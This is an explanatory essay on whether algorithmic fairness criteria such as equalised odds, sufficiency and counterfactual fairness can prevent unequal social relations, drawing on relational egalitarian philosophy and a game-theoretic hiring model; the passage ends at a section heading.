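# Can fairness criteria for algorithms prevent unequal social relations?

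## The fairness criteria and what each requires

Algorithmic fairness is a field of research in computer science, philosophy and law that studies when it is fair to let a formula or a trained model make decisions about people. Banks use such models to price loans, courts to estimate who will reoffend, and employers to choose whom to hire. Much of the field's work concerns fairness criteria, which are mathematical conditions on how a decision procedure distributes its decisions or its mistakes across people or groups. Researchers have proposed dozens of criteria, but most of the argument concerns five of them.

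Suppose a firm uses software to decide who gets a job offer and at what wage. An auditor finds that men and women receive offers at the same rate, that equally able applicants get the same results, and that nobody's result would have changed had their sex been different. The auditor also finds that every applicant is offered the same very low wage. The firm expects that no other employer would pay these applicants more, and they accept because they expect the same. The software is fair by the usual criteria, but some philosophers, who hold that equality means relating to one another without hierarchies of power or esteem, would say that something is still badly wrong. Can fairness criteria prevent such an arrangement, or only ensure equal treatment within it? Fish and Stark (2022) argue in *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair* that the existing criteria cannot prevent it. To assess that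 argument, we need to know exactly what the criteria require.

A decision rule is a function that maps a person's recorded features $X$ to a decision $\hat Y$, here 1 for an offer and 0 for a refusal. The protected attribute $A$ is a feature, such as race or sex, on which decisions should not unfairly depend. Its values sort people into groups. The true label $Y$ is what the firm wants to predict, such as whether the applicant would do the job well. The firm does not know $Y$ when it decides.

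Deleting $A$ from the data rarely works as a remedy, because the remaining features usually allow a good guess at it. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, gives the example of browsing history, where a visit to any single website is weak evidence of a person's sex but many visits together reveal it quite accurately. Most criteria therefore concern the rule's outputs rather than its inputs.

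### Criteria that compare groups

Statistical parity holds when every group receives offers at the same rate:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid A=a)=P(\hat Y=1\mid A=b)$$

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) formally defines statistical parity, which requires groups to be selected at equal or nearly equal rates, and shows why it is not enough. In one of the paper's examples, a firm selects from the minority and the majority at the same rate but deliberately picks unqualified members of the minority, so that their failure will justify turning the minority away later.

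Equalised odds comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. It compares only people with the same true label:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,A=a)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,A=b)\quad\text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1$$

Equalized odds requires that qualified applicants have the same chance of an offer in every group (equal true positive rates), and that unqualified applicants also have the same chance in every group (equal false positive rates). Hardt and colleagues wanted a criterion that a perfectly accurate rule would always satisfy. Such a rule fails statistical parity whenever the proportion of qualified people differs between groups. They also proposed a weaker version, equal opportunity, which keeps only the condition for qualified applicants.

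Sufficiency turns the comparison round. It starts from people who received the same decision and looks at how they turn out:

$$P(Y=1\mid \hat Y=\hat y,A=a)=P(Y=1\mid \hat Y=\hat y,A=b)\quad\text{for each decision } \hat y$$

Sufficiency requires that an offer or a refusal carry the same information about an applicant whichever group the applicant belongs to. Predictive parity applies this requirement only to positive decisions. Calibration is a closely related criterion for scores. It requires, for example, that 70% of the people in each group who score 0.7 turn out positive. *Classification* traces the idea to educational testing in the 1960s, when T. Anne Cleary asked whether knowing a student's race improved the prediction of college grades from a test score. The chapter adds that ordinary training, without any consideration of fairness, tends to produce approximate sufficiency, so a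 regulator who imposes it may change very little.

All three criteria fit a template that Fish and Stark call group fairness. It requires some quantity built from the decision and the true label to be statistically independent of the protected attribute, once another such quantity is held fixed. Statistical parity requires the decision to be independent of the protected attribute, with nothing held fixed. Equalised odds requires the same with the true label held fixed, and sufficiency requires the true label to be independent of the protected attribute with the decision held fixed.

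The three criteria can differ widely. In an invented example, two groups of 100 people apply to the same firm, and 50 are qualified in group A but only 20 in group B.

| | Group a | Group b | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 | |
| Offers to qualified applicants | 40 | 16 | |
| Offers to unqualified applicants | 10 | 16 | |
| Share of all applicants with an offer | 50% | 32% | Statistical parity fails |
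| Share of the qualified with an offer | 80% | 80% | Equalised odds holds |
| Share of the unqualified with an offer | 20% | 20% | Equalised odds holds |
| Share of those with an offer who are qualified | 80% | 50% | Sufficiency fails |
| Share of those refused who are qualified | 20% | 6% | Sufficiency fails |

The firm could achieve sufficiency with the same applicants by making 80 offers in group a, 48 of them to qualified people, and 20 offers in group b, 12 of them to qualified people. In both groups, 60% of offers would then go to qualified applicants, and 10% of those refused would be qualified. But a qualified member of group a would have a 96% chance of an offer, compared with 60% for a qualified member of group b. Statistical parity is even easier to achieve. The firm could make 50 offers in each group, and it would satisfy the criterion even if all 50 of group b's offers went to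 unqualified people.

### Why equalised odds and sufficiency conflict

No cleverer rule would have passed both tests in the example, short of one that made no false offers. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the reason from a single identity. Write $p$ for a group's base rate, the share of its members whose true label is positive; PPV for the share of positive decisions that turn out right; and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. Then in every group

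$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

For group a in the table, this gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, which matches its false positive rate of 20%. If group b's PPV rose from 50% to 80%, to match group a's, and its FNR stayed at 20%, its false positive rate would have to fall to 5%, because its first factor is 0.25. The two groups' false positive rates would then differ. When two groups have equal PPVs but different base rates, their false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal.

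Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the corresponding theorem for scores. Calibration within each group is compatible with equal average scores across groups for people with the same true label only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. These conditions can hold approximately only if one of those two cases approximately holds. More recently, Benger and Ligett, in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, describe some limited further settings in which separation (another name for equalised odds) and sufficiency coexist. They also show that, when the data reveal the protected attribute, a designer can trade a larger violation of one for a smaller violation of the other along a continuous curve.

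The conflict became famous through COMPAS, a score from the company Northpointe that many American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with arrests over the next two years, counting medium and high scores as higher risk. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that among defendants with no new arrest, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a higher-risk score. Among those with a new arrest, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had received a low score. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased, and it clearly fails equalised odds.

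Northpointe answered that a higher-risk score predicted about equally well in both groups. ProPublica's own counts roughly support this, since 63% of black and 59% of white defendants with such a score were arrested again. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp went further in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* and called ProPublica's statistics faulty. Chouldechova added that ProPublica's and Northpointe's findings are connected. In these data 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and when base rates differ this much, an imperfect score with equal predictive values must have unequal error rates.

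*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein 2019) found that a data processing error had inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error shifts the predictive values but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so it does not undermine ProPublica's main complaint. The maxim of treating like cases alike does not settle the dispute either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* observes that both sides can appeal to it, one counting people as alike when they will behave alike and the other when they have the same score.

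### Criteria that compare individuals

Equal rates between groups leave a firm free to treat any particular applicant absurdly. Dwork and colleagues therefore proposed a condition on pairs of people. Let $d(x,x')$ measure, from 0 to 1, how different two applicants are for the purposes of the job. Let $M(x)$ be the lottery over decisions that applicant $x$ faces under the rule. Individual fairness is the condition

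$$D(M(x),M(x'))\le d(x,x')\quad\text{for every pair } x,x'$$

where $D$ is a distance between lotteries. With two possible decisions and the standard statistical distance, $D$ is simply the gap between the two applicants' chances of an offer, so applicants who are 0.1 apart may differ by at most ten percentage points. This is also why the definition speaks of lotteries. A sharp cut-off would give two nearly identical applicants, one just above it and one just below, a certain offer and a certain refusal. Everything now hangs on $d$, and Dwork and colleagues count justifying such a measure among the hardest parts of their proposal. They imagined that a regulator might impose it, or a civil rights organisation propose it, and that it would be public and open to revision.

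Counterfactual fairness compares a person with a hypothetical version of the same person. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, gave the definition. Write $\hat Y_{a'}$ for the decision that a person would receive if the protected attribute were set to $a'$. For someone with features $x$ and actual attribute $a$, the condition is

$$P(\hat Y_{a'}=y\mid x,a)=P(\hat Y_{a}=y\mid x,a)$$

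for every decision $y$ and every other value $a'$ that the attribute could take. The formula presupposes a causal model: a set of equations for how each feature depends on others and on unobserved background factors. The check has three steps. The auditor infers from an actual person's record what that person's background factors probably are, then sets the protected attribute to its other value in the equations, and finally recomputes everything downstream of it, including the decision. The probability of each decision must come out the same.

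"Counterfactual Fairness" illustrates its criterion with car insurance. Suppose aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to like red cars. Members of a certain race also tend to like red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that ignores race and charges more for red cars will overcharge members of that race. This pricing rule fails the criterion because changing a driver's race in the model changes the likely colour of the car, and so the price. In a simple linear version of the example, the insurer can fix this by including race in the calculation, which lets it separate the drivers who chose red out of aggression from the rest.

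Counterfactual fairness can also fail where equalised odds holds. If prejudice among employers keeps some borrowers out of work, and unemployment makes them default, a lender that predicted every default perfectly would satisfy equalised odds. It would still fail the test of Kusner and colleagues, because race is a cause of those borrowers' defaults in the causal model. They see the clash between error rates and predictive values as less important than it looks, because they would not base decisions on the true label at all where the protected attribute affects it. A drawback of their test is that it depends on an assumed causal model.

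### Comparison, and what lies outside it

All five criteria compare one group with another, one person with another, or a person with a counterfactual self, and none of them specifies how well anyone must fare. A firm that refuses everybody, for example, has equal offer rates of zero. Hardt and colleagues note that a constant decision trivially satisfies equalised odds, and Dwork and colleagues that giving everyone the same lottery always satisfies individual fairness. A constant decision also stays the same under a counterfactual change of race. Such a firm can violate only sufficiency, and only when the groups' base rates differ. The same reasoning applies to a firm that pays everyone the same miserable wage. This is why Fish and Stark object that people can be treated "equally but equally badly".

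Another chapter of the same textbook, *Relative notions of fairness*, describes an employer who decides that what matters in a recruit is willingness to accept a particularly low salary. Individual fairness then requires the employer to treat applicants alike if they are equally sensitive to pay, and the chapter concludes that the principle has little substance beyond consistency. A defender could fairly answer that discrimination is a comparative wrong and that low pay for everyone is a matter for minimum-wage law. If so, a firm that passes every fairness test has shown only that it avoids one kind of wrong.

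The criteria also describe only a rule and the population it is applied to. For a yes-or-no decision, a yes-or-no label and two groups, the three group criteria depend only on the share of people in each of the eight combinations of decision, label and group. Individual fairness also needs a similarity measure, and counterfactual fairness needs a causal model, but neither takes the surrounding institution into account. The formulas do not include what other employers would pay, who can afford to turn down an offer, or what the firm will do next year.

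The criteria's most awkward omission is how decisions affect people over time. *Classification* points out that the standard set-up treats the population as a fixed table, in which a decision cannot affect the outcome it predicts. Hiring decisions can affect those outcomes. The chapter describes a company that hires from two groups at the same rate but selects carefully from one and carelessly from the other. This satisfies statistical parity, yet the carelessly chosen recruits do worse and leave their group with a poor record, which the company may consult when it next hires. Dwork and colleagues call their own approach "local" and acknowledge that local solutions do not generally add up to a just whole.

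### Equilibria, and what it takes to rule one out

How a population changes depends on what people choose to do, and the standard tool for studying those choices is equilibrium. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each party, in which nobody expects to gain by changing only their own. It need not be good for anyone. For example, a firm might offer good jobs only to group a because it expects members of group b not to train for them. Members of group b then don't train because they won't be offered the jobs. The firm's expectation is correct, and neither side gains by changing its strategy alone, though both might gain if they changed together. This is a discriminatory equilibrium between groups of candidates, in which one group does worse although nothing about its members' ability makes that necessary.

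A fairness constraint removes or penalizes some of the firm's strategies. It rules out an equilibrium if the firm can no longer play its old strategy or if someone now gains by changing theirs. Statistical parity would rule out the equilibrium just described, because the firm could no longer make all its offers to group a, but it does not determine what happens next. Group b might start to train, or the firm might hire its members untrained and continue to expect little of them. If the strategies in an equilibrium already satisfy the criterion, the constraint affects only options that nobody was using, and everyone carries on as before. Fish and Stark claim that a badly paid candidate can be stuck in an equilibrium of this sort.

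People use fairness criteria for different purposes, and a criterion can serve one purpose but fail at another. An auditor may use a criterion to detect a disparity, as ProPublica did in Broward County, which requires only that the criterion be measurable. A regulator may use it to forbid the disparity at one moment. Hardt and colleagues provide a method for this, which takes the scores of a finished model and sets the cut-offs for each group, with some randomisation if necessary, so that the error rates are equal. Removing the incentives that reproduce the disparity is much harder, because it depends on how the firm, the applicants and rival employers respond to the constraint.

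Hardt and colleagues argue that equalised odds gives decision makers a reason to collect better data about the disadvantaged group, because it shifts the burden of poor prediction from that group to the decision makers. This is plausible when better data are cheap, but when they are expensive, a firm can instead equalise its error rates by making worse decisions about the group it already predicts well.

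## Equal shares and equal social relations

Relational egalitarians would object to a firm that offers every applicant the same very low wage. They think equality consists in people treating one another as equals, so that nobody is dominated or considered unworthy of attention. Distributive egalitarians think people are equals when they have equal amounts of some good, such as income, welfare or opportunity. The fairness criteria have the form of distributive principles, because each compares what people receive, or would have received, from a decision rule. If relational egalitarians are right, a rule could satisfy all the criteria and still leave unequal social relations, the more important inequality, in place.

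### Against compensating people for bad luck

Anderson (1999) gave the best-known defence of the relational view in *What Is the Point of Equality?*, where she set out to refute what she called luck egalitarianism, then one of the dominant positions among philosophers of equality. Arneson (2000), in *Luck egalitarianism and prioritarianism*, describes the aim of luck egalitarianism as removing, so far as possible, the effects of bad luck that befalls people through no fault or choice of their own. The theory distinguishes option luck, the outcome of a person's voluntary and foreseeable gambles, from brute luck, which covers everything else. On this view, society should compensate people for bad brute luck but not for bad option luck.

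Anderson judges luck egalitarianism by whether its principles express equal respect and concern for every citizen. Some of her cases concern people who are worse off because of their own choices. In one, an uninsured driver makes an illegal turn, causes a crash and ends up on a respirator. The driver has no claim of justice to further treatment under the strictest version of the theory, which she takes from the philosopher Eric Rakowski. A mother who gives up paid work to look after her children has no claim either, even if she depends entirely on a husband who earns. Most luck egalitarians want to avoid these results and would make insurance compulsory, but Anderson thinks they can justify this only by telling citizens that they are too foolish to run their own lives.

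Luck egalitarianism does help people with bad brute luck, but Anderson objects to its grounds for doing so. She imagines the letters that a "State Equality Board" would send with its cheques. In the letter to the untalented, the board explains that their abilities are too meagre to have much market value, and that more productive citizens will share what they have made. She argues that these people would be claiming help as inferiors, when they should be claiming it as equals. Officials would also have to ask intrusive questions, such as whether a smoker who took up the habit in the army should have tried harder to quit.

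The letters are probably the weakest part of Anderson's case. A luck egalitarian could avoid the insult by writing that society owes the recipient help because the misfortune was not the recipient's doing. The cases about choice are harder to answer, and they matter more for hiring. Anderson points out that people's freedom to choose among their options does not justify the options themselves. An applicant who accepts a miserable wage because nothing better seems available has made a voluntary choice, but the wage may still be unjust.

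Cass (2024), in *The distinctiveness of relational equality*, observes that the literature has tended to contrast relational equality with only one rival, luck egalitarianism. Even a complete refutation of luck egalitarianism would not refute other distributive views. None of the fairness criteria is a luck egalitarian principle, so the relevant part of Anderson's work is her own account of what equality is.

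### What it means to relate as equals

Anderson gives egalitarian justice a negative aim, to end oppression, and a positive aim, to create a community whose members stand in relations of equality. Drawing on the political theorist Iris Marion Young, she defines oppression as social relationships in which some people dominate, exploit, marginalise, demean or inflict violence on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) lists Young's five "faces" of oppression as exploitation, marginalisation, powerlessness, violence and cultural imperialism. Most of these can exist even among people with equal incomes.

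The two aims overlap but are not the same. Anderson thinks that standing as equals requires careers open to talent. She therefore takes seriously the complaint of a senior manager who cannot get the top job because she is a woman, even though the manager is privileged in most respects and someone who cared only about ending oppression might ignore her. Anderson has her own reason to want hiring without discrimination, so a relational egalitarian need not regard fair selection as a distraction.

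On Anderson's account, two people are equals when each accepts a duty to justify their actions by principles acceptable to the other, and both take mutual consultation, reciprocation and recognition for granted. Scheffler, in *The Practice of Equality*, also treats equality as an ideal for certain relationships, and he offers a sharper test, quoted in Bengtson's *Unjust Equal Relations* (2025). In an equal relationship, each party is disposed to let the other's strong interests constrain their decisions as much as their own do, and normally acts on that disposition. An employer who considers only how little an applicant will accept fails this test. But Scheffler models his ideal partly on friendship and marriage, and it may be too demanding for people who meet only to agree on a wage.

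### Hierarchies of power, esteem and standing

Relational egalitarians tend to be clearer about what they oppose than about what they want. In a 2012 handbook chapter, Anderson defined social hierarchy as durable inequality between groups, sustained by laws, norms or habits. emptywheel's *Freedom and Equality* (2019), a blog post about the chapter, reports that she distinguished hierarchies of command, esteem and standing. Anderson's *Challenges to Creating an Egalitarian Society* (2024) keeps these three types but refers to the first as power instead of command.

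In a hierarchy of power, superiors can order inferiors about, restrict their liberty or harm them without having to answer to them for it. Patriarchal marriage laws gave husbands such power over their wives, even where a valid marriage required the bride's consent. Sometimes no single person is in command. Property owners, police officers and shelter officials each restrict homeless people a little, and together they leave them hardly anywhere to sleep or use a toilet.

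In a hierarchy of esteem, people admire one group and hold another in contempt. If they think a group is incompetent, for example, they may exclude its members from skilled jobs and dismiss what they say. Standing is about whose interests count when others decide what to do. Anderson gives the example of police officers, who often forgive serious infractions by the rich but pursue the poor with petty fines.

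The same groups usually come out on top in all three, but there are exceptions. A woman who married into wealth under the old English and American law of coverture could be highly esteemed and still be powerless against her husband. Jews in Germany before the Second World War, and ethnic Chinese in Indonesia and the Philippines, were economically successful but stigmatized. A single overall score for status would hide these cases.

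Niko Kolodny, another relational egalitarian, divides social standing into slightly different components, which Bengtson reports as power, de facto authority (how far others generally comply with one's requests) and consideration (how much regard one attracts through attributes such as race or wealth). These can be compared between any two people, whereas Anderson's hierarchies hold between groups. The difference affects the example of the firm with one low wage. If its applicants come from every race and both sexes, Anderson can call the result a social hierarchy only by treating employers and workers as the groups, which she can do because her list includes class. Kolodny can compare the employer with a single applicant.

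Egalitarians need not condemn every difference in rank. Anderson sets aside organisational hierarchy, the ranking of offices within a firm or agency, as something egalitarians have tools to keep in check, although she warns that it is often oppressive. Wolff notes in *Equality and Hierarchy* that liberal egalitarians commonly accept hierarchies of esteem that lead to nothing beyond admiration, as well as differences in reward that serve a justified purpose under genuine equality of opportunity.

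In *Durable Social Hierarchies*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Anderson describes an employer who unconsciously favours an applicant for wearing his favourite colour. The choice may be unjustified, but she considers it irrelevant to equality because it does not help build a lasting hierarchy. Yet it would violate individual fairness, which requires similar decisions for similar people, unless the measure of similarity included clothes. Fairness criteria can therefore rule out conduct that relational egalitarians accept, as well as allow conduct that they object to.

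### Cases where shares and relations come apart

Anderson would object to a master's power over his servant even if the master paid the servant as much as he kept for himself and never gave an unreasonable order. The servant would still live at the mercy of the master's will, and the master could change his mind tomorrow. On Kolodny's account, however, greater power does not make someone a superior if they are resolutely disposed not to use it and regard this restraint as something to which the other person is entitled. A merely good-natured master does not meet this condition, because he thinks of his restraint as a kindness, and a master who did meet it would hardly be a master any more. Anderson likewise calls state communist societies grossly inegalitarian, however equally they distribute resources, because party leaders dominate everyone else.

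A couple with equal incomes fails Scheffler's test if one partner decides where they live, what they buy and whom they see. But how a couple divides its income also matters. Anderson supports a proposal by Susan Moller Okin, a feminist political philosopher, to split a wage earner's pay between husband and wife, so that the one who cares for the children is less vulnerable to domination and exploitation. This gives the carer some means of resistance but does not guarantee her a say in decisions, and Anderson adds that equality may also require men to share the caring.

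Taking turns would not make the couple equals. Cass considers two people who swap the roles of master and servant every few years, spending equal time in each. They have equal power over their whole lives, but at any given time one is the other's master.

Two groups may also have equal incomes while one holds the other in contempt. The US Supreme Court declared in *Brown v. Board of Education* that racially segregated schools were inherently unequal. Anderson stresses in her SSRC essay that equal funding would not have changed this, because the point of segregation was to stigmatise black people. She makes the same point about civil partnerships that carry all the legal rights of marriage, when the state reserves marriage itself for heterosexual couples.

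In the reverse case, a well-paid surgeon and a bus driver treat each other with respect, have the same vote and get the same hearing from officials. Anderson is not very troubled by their income gap in itself, provided the driver has enough to function as an equal in society. She would accept a smaller gap where money more easily buys influence or respect. *Affirmative action and relational egalitarianism* likewise notes that a society of equals is compatible with a fairly wide range of distributions once it has reduced gross inequalities. Many distributive egalitarians would say this view allows too large an income gap.

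Two societies can have the same shares and differ only in how their institutions produced them. Ronzoni (2014), in *Featured Philosop-her*, compares two societies in which women are equally poor. One forbids women to do paid work, while the other allows it and bans discrimination but enforces the ban laxly. We cannot distinguish the two using a theory based only on what people end up with.

Cass recounts a similar example from Christian Schemmel, whose work Ronzoni draws on, about a region where the water is barely drinkable. The pollution may be natural and too expensive to remove, the state may have neglected an affordable repair, or the state may have dumped waste there because a religious minority lives in the region. Schemmel thinks the dumping is worst because it expresses contempt, even if the water is equally bad in all three cases.

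The case closest to the fairness criteria is a boss who makes unwelcome sexual advances to all employees, men and women alike. Anderson takes this stock example from debates about discrimination law. The rates of harassment are equal for both sexes, but the employees' complaint is about what the boss can do to them, and it would be the same if there were only one employee.

### Is relational equality just a longer list of goods?

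Many distributive egalitarians accept these verdicts but deny that they call for a different kind of equality. Cass calls their argument the reductionist challenge, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects versions of it with Lippert-Rasmussen, Cordelli and Gheaus. It can be set out in four premises:

1. Power, esteem and standing are good for the people who have them, and it is bad to lack them.
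2. People have more or less of these goods, so a society can distribute them equally or unequally.
3. Relational egalitarians object to hierarchy because some people have less of these goods than others.
4. Any view that objects to people's having unequal amounts of a good is distributive.

It follows that relational equality is a form of distributive equality that counts more things, such as power, as goods to distribute. On this view, the servant with the kind master has enough money but too little power, and justice requires distributing power better.

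Hardly anyone would deny the first premise. Several relational egalitarians, including O'Neill and Elford, reject the third because they hold that equal relations have a value beyond what they do for any individual. In the encyclopedia's example, care home staff address an old woman like a small child. The entry argues that this disrespect would be wrong even if she did not notice it and suffered no harm. Some philosophers find it mysterious that something could have value without benefiting anybody. The entry adds that it matters both that some people dominate and that others are at their mercy, and a table of who lacks what leaves out the dominators' conduct.

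The entry also describes two people who dominate or dehumanise each other. They have equal power, so a purely distributive account should count them as equals. But according to the entry, they do not treat each other as equals. Lippert-Rasmussen disagrees about such cases.

Cass examines the usual ways of distinguishing relational from distributive equality and finds none entirely satisfactory. Anderson argues that relational egalitarians justify their claims as demands that people make on one another, while distributive egalitarians judge from an impartial standpoint. But Ronald Dworkin, a leading distributive egalitarian, derives equal shares from an imagined auction among shipwrecked people who recognise one another's equal claims. The fact that power and status exist only between people doesn't separate the two views either, because ownership also exists only between people. Restricting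 concern to people who actually deal with one another fails as well, since a distributive egalitarian can accept the same restriction.

Cass's own answer is based on civic status, a person's rank as a citizen. Civic status depends on comparison more deeply than a master's degree does, because a high rank cannot exist unless someone else has a low one. A master's degree is worth less on the job market if everyone has one, but it is still a master's degree. No one can have equal status unless everyone does. So it makes little sense to give some people a lower civic status in order to improve the position of the worst off, although that aim may well justify unequal incomes. A person also cannot make up for years of low status with years of high status, as the example of the master and servant who take turns shows.

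This seems to be the best of the replies, but Cass concedes that civic status depends partly on the distribution of liberties, income and education. A reductionist could also still call status a good, though one with peculiar rules, and the two sides would then disagree about little except the word "distributive".

Whichever side is right, the fairness criteria leave out power and esteem, because they compare decisions and errors. The obvious repair, if the reductionists are right, is to measure more goods. That will be harder if Cass is right, because determining a person's status requires knowing what other people are able to do, as well as what is in that person's own record.

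### How much equality, and of what

The requirement to "relate as equals" can also be interpreted in more than one way. Bengtson finds that whether equal relations can be unjust depends on the version of relational egalitarianism. One version requires everyone with moral status to relate as equals, so no equal relation is unjust. Another requires moral equals to relate as equals and moral unequals to relate as unequals. On this second version, if parents and small children differ in moral status because they differ in their capacity for rational agency, it would be unjust for a toddler to have as much say as a parent.

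Two further versions take account of how people have behaved. On the negative version, hierarchies are unjust if people are not responsible for them, but it does not address whether equal relations can be unjust. The positive version requires relations to reflect how responsibly people have acted. Bengtson discusses an example of Schmidt's in which Petra burns 90% of her salary every time she is paid, and the state keeps making up the loss so that she remains everyone's equal. On the positive version, her equality is unjust because others bear the cost of her conduct. Bengtson concludes that such views give a reason to grant some people less political power, which few relational egalitarians would welcome. On all four versions, however, a hierarchy between an employer and ordinary adult applicants who have acted no less responsibly than the employer would be unjust.

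Anderson holds that equal relations require everyone to have effective access to enough resources to avoid oppression and to function as an equal in society. How much is enough varies with custom, climate and individual need, so a person who cannot walk may be entitled to more than one who can. Schemmel (2010), in *Domination, Social Status, and Distributive Inequality*, argues that relational egalitarians need not settle for such a minimum, because even when everyone has enough, a large gap may let the rich dominate others.

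Anderson applies the minimum to wages. She argues that a society must, if it can, ensure that every job pays enough for an able-bodied person who works full time to have the basic means of functioning as an equal. A firm that offers everyone the same very low wage may violate this condition, even if it treats its applicants evenly. She also says that equals are free to secure the fair value of their labour, but this value is hard to quantify. She regards the economy as joint production and thinks it arbitrary to credit specific parts of the output to specific people, so she cannot define a fair wage simply as what each worker adds.

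Having more than the minimum does not guarantee equal relations, as the examples of the servant and the couple show. A minimum wage would protect the firm's applicants from destitution but would not by itself give them any say over their work or stop the firm from treating them with contempt.

### The decision-maker as a party to the relation

Someone who makes decisions about other people can create a hierarchy among those people. In another of Schmidt's examples, a nightclub tells its bouncer, Bella, to admit very few black people. Bella, who is black herself, lets in a group of rich white schoolboys and turns away their black friend Carlton. Her decision makes Carlton his friends' inferior, although they did nothing to him. Criteria that compare groups are designed to detect this kind of inequality, and the club's admission rates would show it clearly.

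Carlton also has a relation to the club, which can turn him away without giving a reason. Comparing him with his friends doesn't tell us about that relation, which would be the same if the club turned all of them away. This kind of relation matters even more in hiring, because the firm is bargaining with its applicants over how much of the gain from their work each side will keep.

Cass imagines a society in which an algorithm that nobody controls makes every social decision. Its members might well be one another's equals, although Cass thinks a well-functioning democracy is preferable. Hiring software is different because, even if it has no power or contempt of its own, a firm chooses what it is for and benefits when wages are low. A test for equal relations would therefore have to account for what the firm gains from a deal and what the applicant can do if the deal fails. Fish and Stark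 include both by modelling hiring as a game between a firm and a candidate.

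## A hiring market in which false beliefs keep wages low

Fish and Stark begin with two equally qualified candidates for the same job. In scenario A, the firm and the candidate both believe that the candidate has few other options, or only worse-paid ones. The firm offers a low wage and the candidate takes it. In scenario B, both believe that the candidate has plenty of options, so the firm makes a quick and generous offer. The scenarios differ only in what the firm and the candidate believe, and the firm need not dislike anyone. The low wage in scenario A can last even if the beliefs behind it are false.

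### The game

A firm offers a candidate a wage $w$ between 0 and 3, which stands for salary and benefits together, and the candidate accepts or refuses. If the candidate accepts, the payoffs are

$$\text{firm: } 2-w\qquad \text{candidate: } w-1$$

If the candidate refuses, both fall back on the rest of the market. The firm fills the job on terms equivalent to a wage of $o(f)$, and the candidate finds work elsewhere at a wage of $o(x)$. These are their outside options, and the payoffs become

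$$\text{firm: } 2-o(f)\qquad \text{candidate: } o(x)-1$$

The constants reflect need. A firm with an unfilled job has a payoff of −1, and so does a candidate without work. A wage of 0 leaves the candidate at −1, no better off than without work, and a wage of 3 does the same to the firm. The candidate breaks even at a wage of 1 and the firm at a wage of 2. Whatever wage they agree on, their payoffs add up to 1, which is the surplus they divide. At a wage of 1.5, each gets half.

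The two outside wages can differ, because a firm may be able to cheaply replace a worker whom another employer would pay well. Fish and Stark treat the market as a third player with a fixed strategy and no payoffs of its own. If neither the firm nor the worker knows the outside wages, what they don't know is therefore another player's strategy. This lets Fish and Stark call the game one of complete information, in which everyone knows the rules and everyone's payoffs.

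### Beliefs that nobody tests

The standard kind of equilibrium, Nash equilibrium, requires people to be right about what the others would do in every situation that could arise, including situations that never do. Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, relaxed this requirement. Write $s_i$ for the strategy of party $i$, $\mu_i$ for that party's beliefs about the others, and $u_i(s_i,\mu_i)$ for the payoff that the party expects. Both kinds of equilibrium impose two conditions on every party:

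1. $s_i$ gives the highest expected payoff $u_i(\cdot,\mu_i)$ of all the strategies available to $i$.
2. $\mu_i$ is correct about what the others do at every decision point in a set $H$.

In a Nash equilibrium, $H$ contains all the other parties' decision points, while in a self-confirming equilibrium it contains only those that play reaches. Every Nash equilibrium is therefore self-confirming, but in a self-confirming equilibrium the parties can hold false beliefs about decision points that play doesn't reach. Levine and Fudenberg point out that the parties could keep repeating such an equilibrium without observing anything that contradicts their beliefs.

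In the hiring game, the market moves only after a refusal. If the candidate accepts, nobody sees what the market would have done, and the second condition puts no limit on what either side believes about it. Let $o_f(x)$ be the wage that the firm thinks the candidate could earn elsewhere, $o_x(x)$ the candidate's own estimate of the same wage, and $o_f(f)$ what the firm thinks a replacement would cost. Proposition 3.1 in Fish and Stark states that if

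$$o_f(f)\ \ge\ o_f(x)\ \ge\ o_x(x)$$

then there is a self-confirming equilibrium in which the firm offers $o_f(x)$ and the candidate accepts.

The candidate accepts because the offer is at least as good as what they expect to find elsewhere. The firm believes that the candidate would refuse a lower offer and that a replacement would cost at least as much as the current one, so it has no reason to offer less or more. Each side correctly predicts what the other does. The condition doesn't depend on the true outside wages, so any wage can be an equilibrium wage. Any offer between 0 and 3 is an equilibrium if both sides think the candidate could earn exactly that much elsewhere and the firm thinks a replacement would cost 3.

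Suppose the candidate could really earn 1.5 elsewhere and the firm could hire a replacement for 1. Both believe that the candidate could earn only 0.5 elsewhere, and the firm believes that a replacement would cost it 3. The firm offers 0.5, expecting a payoff of 1.5 if the candidate accepts and −1 if the candidate refuses. The candidate expects −0.5 either way and accepts. Both get the payoffs they expected, and neither learns that another employer would have paid the candidate three times as much.

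The outcome would be the same if only the candidate were mistaken. The firm's mistake about replacements doesn't change its offer, because the true cost of 1 is also above 0.5. And even if the firm knew that the candidate could earn 1.5, it would still offer 0.5 if it also knew that the candidate was unaware of this and would accept 0.5.

Fish and Stark mention equilibria in which the firm thinks the candidate could do better elsewhere but expects them to accept anyway. They call these equilibria unrealistic because, given what the firm believes, a rational candidate should refuse. They seem to dismiss these cases too quickly, since employers may know more about pay than applicants do. A firm that knowingly profits from an applicant's ignorance is arguably a clearer case of an unequal relation than a firm that shares that ignorance.

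### The same offer under correct beliefs

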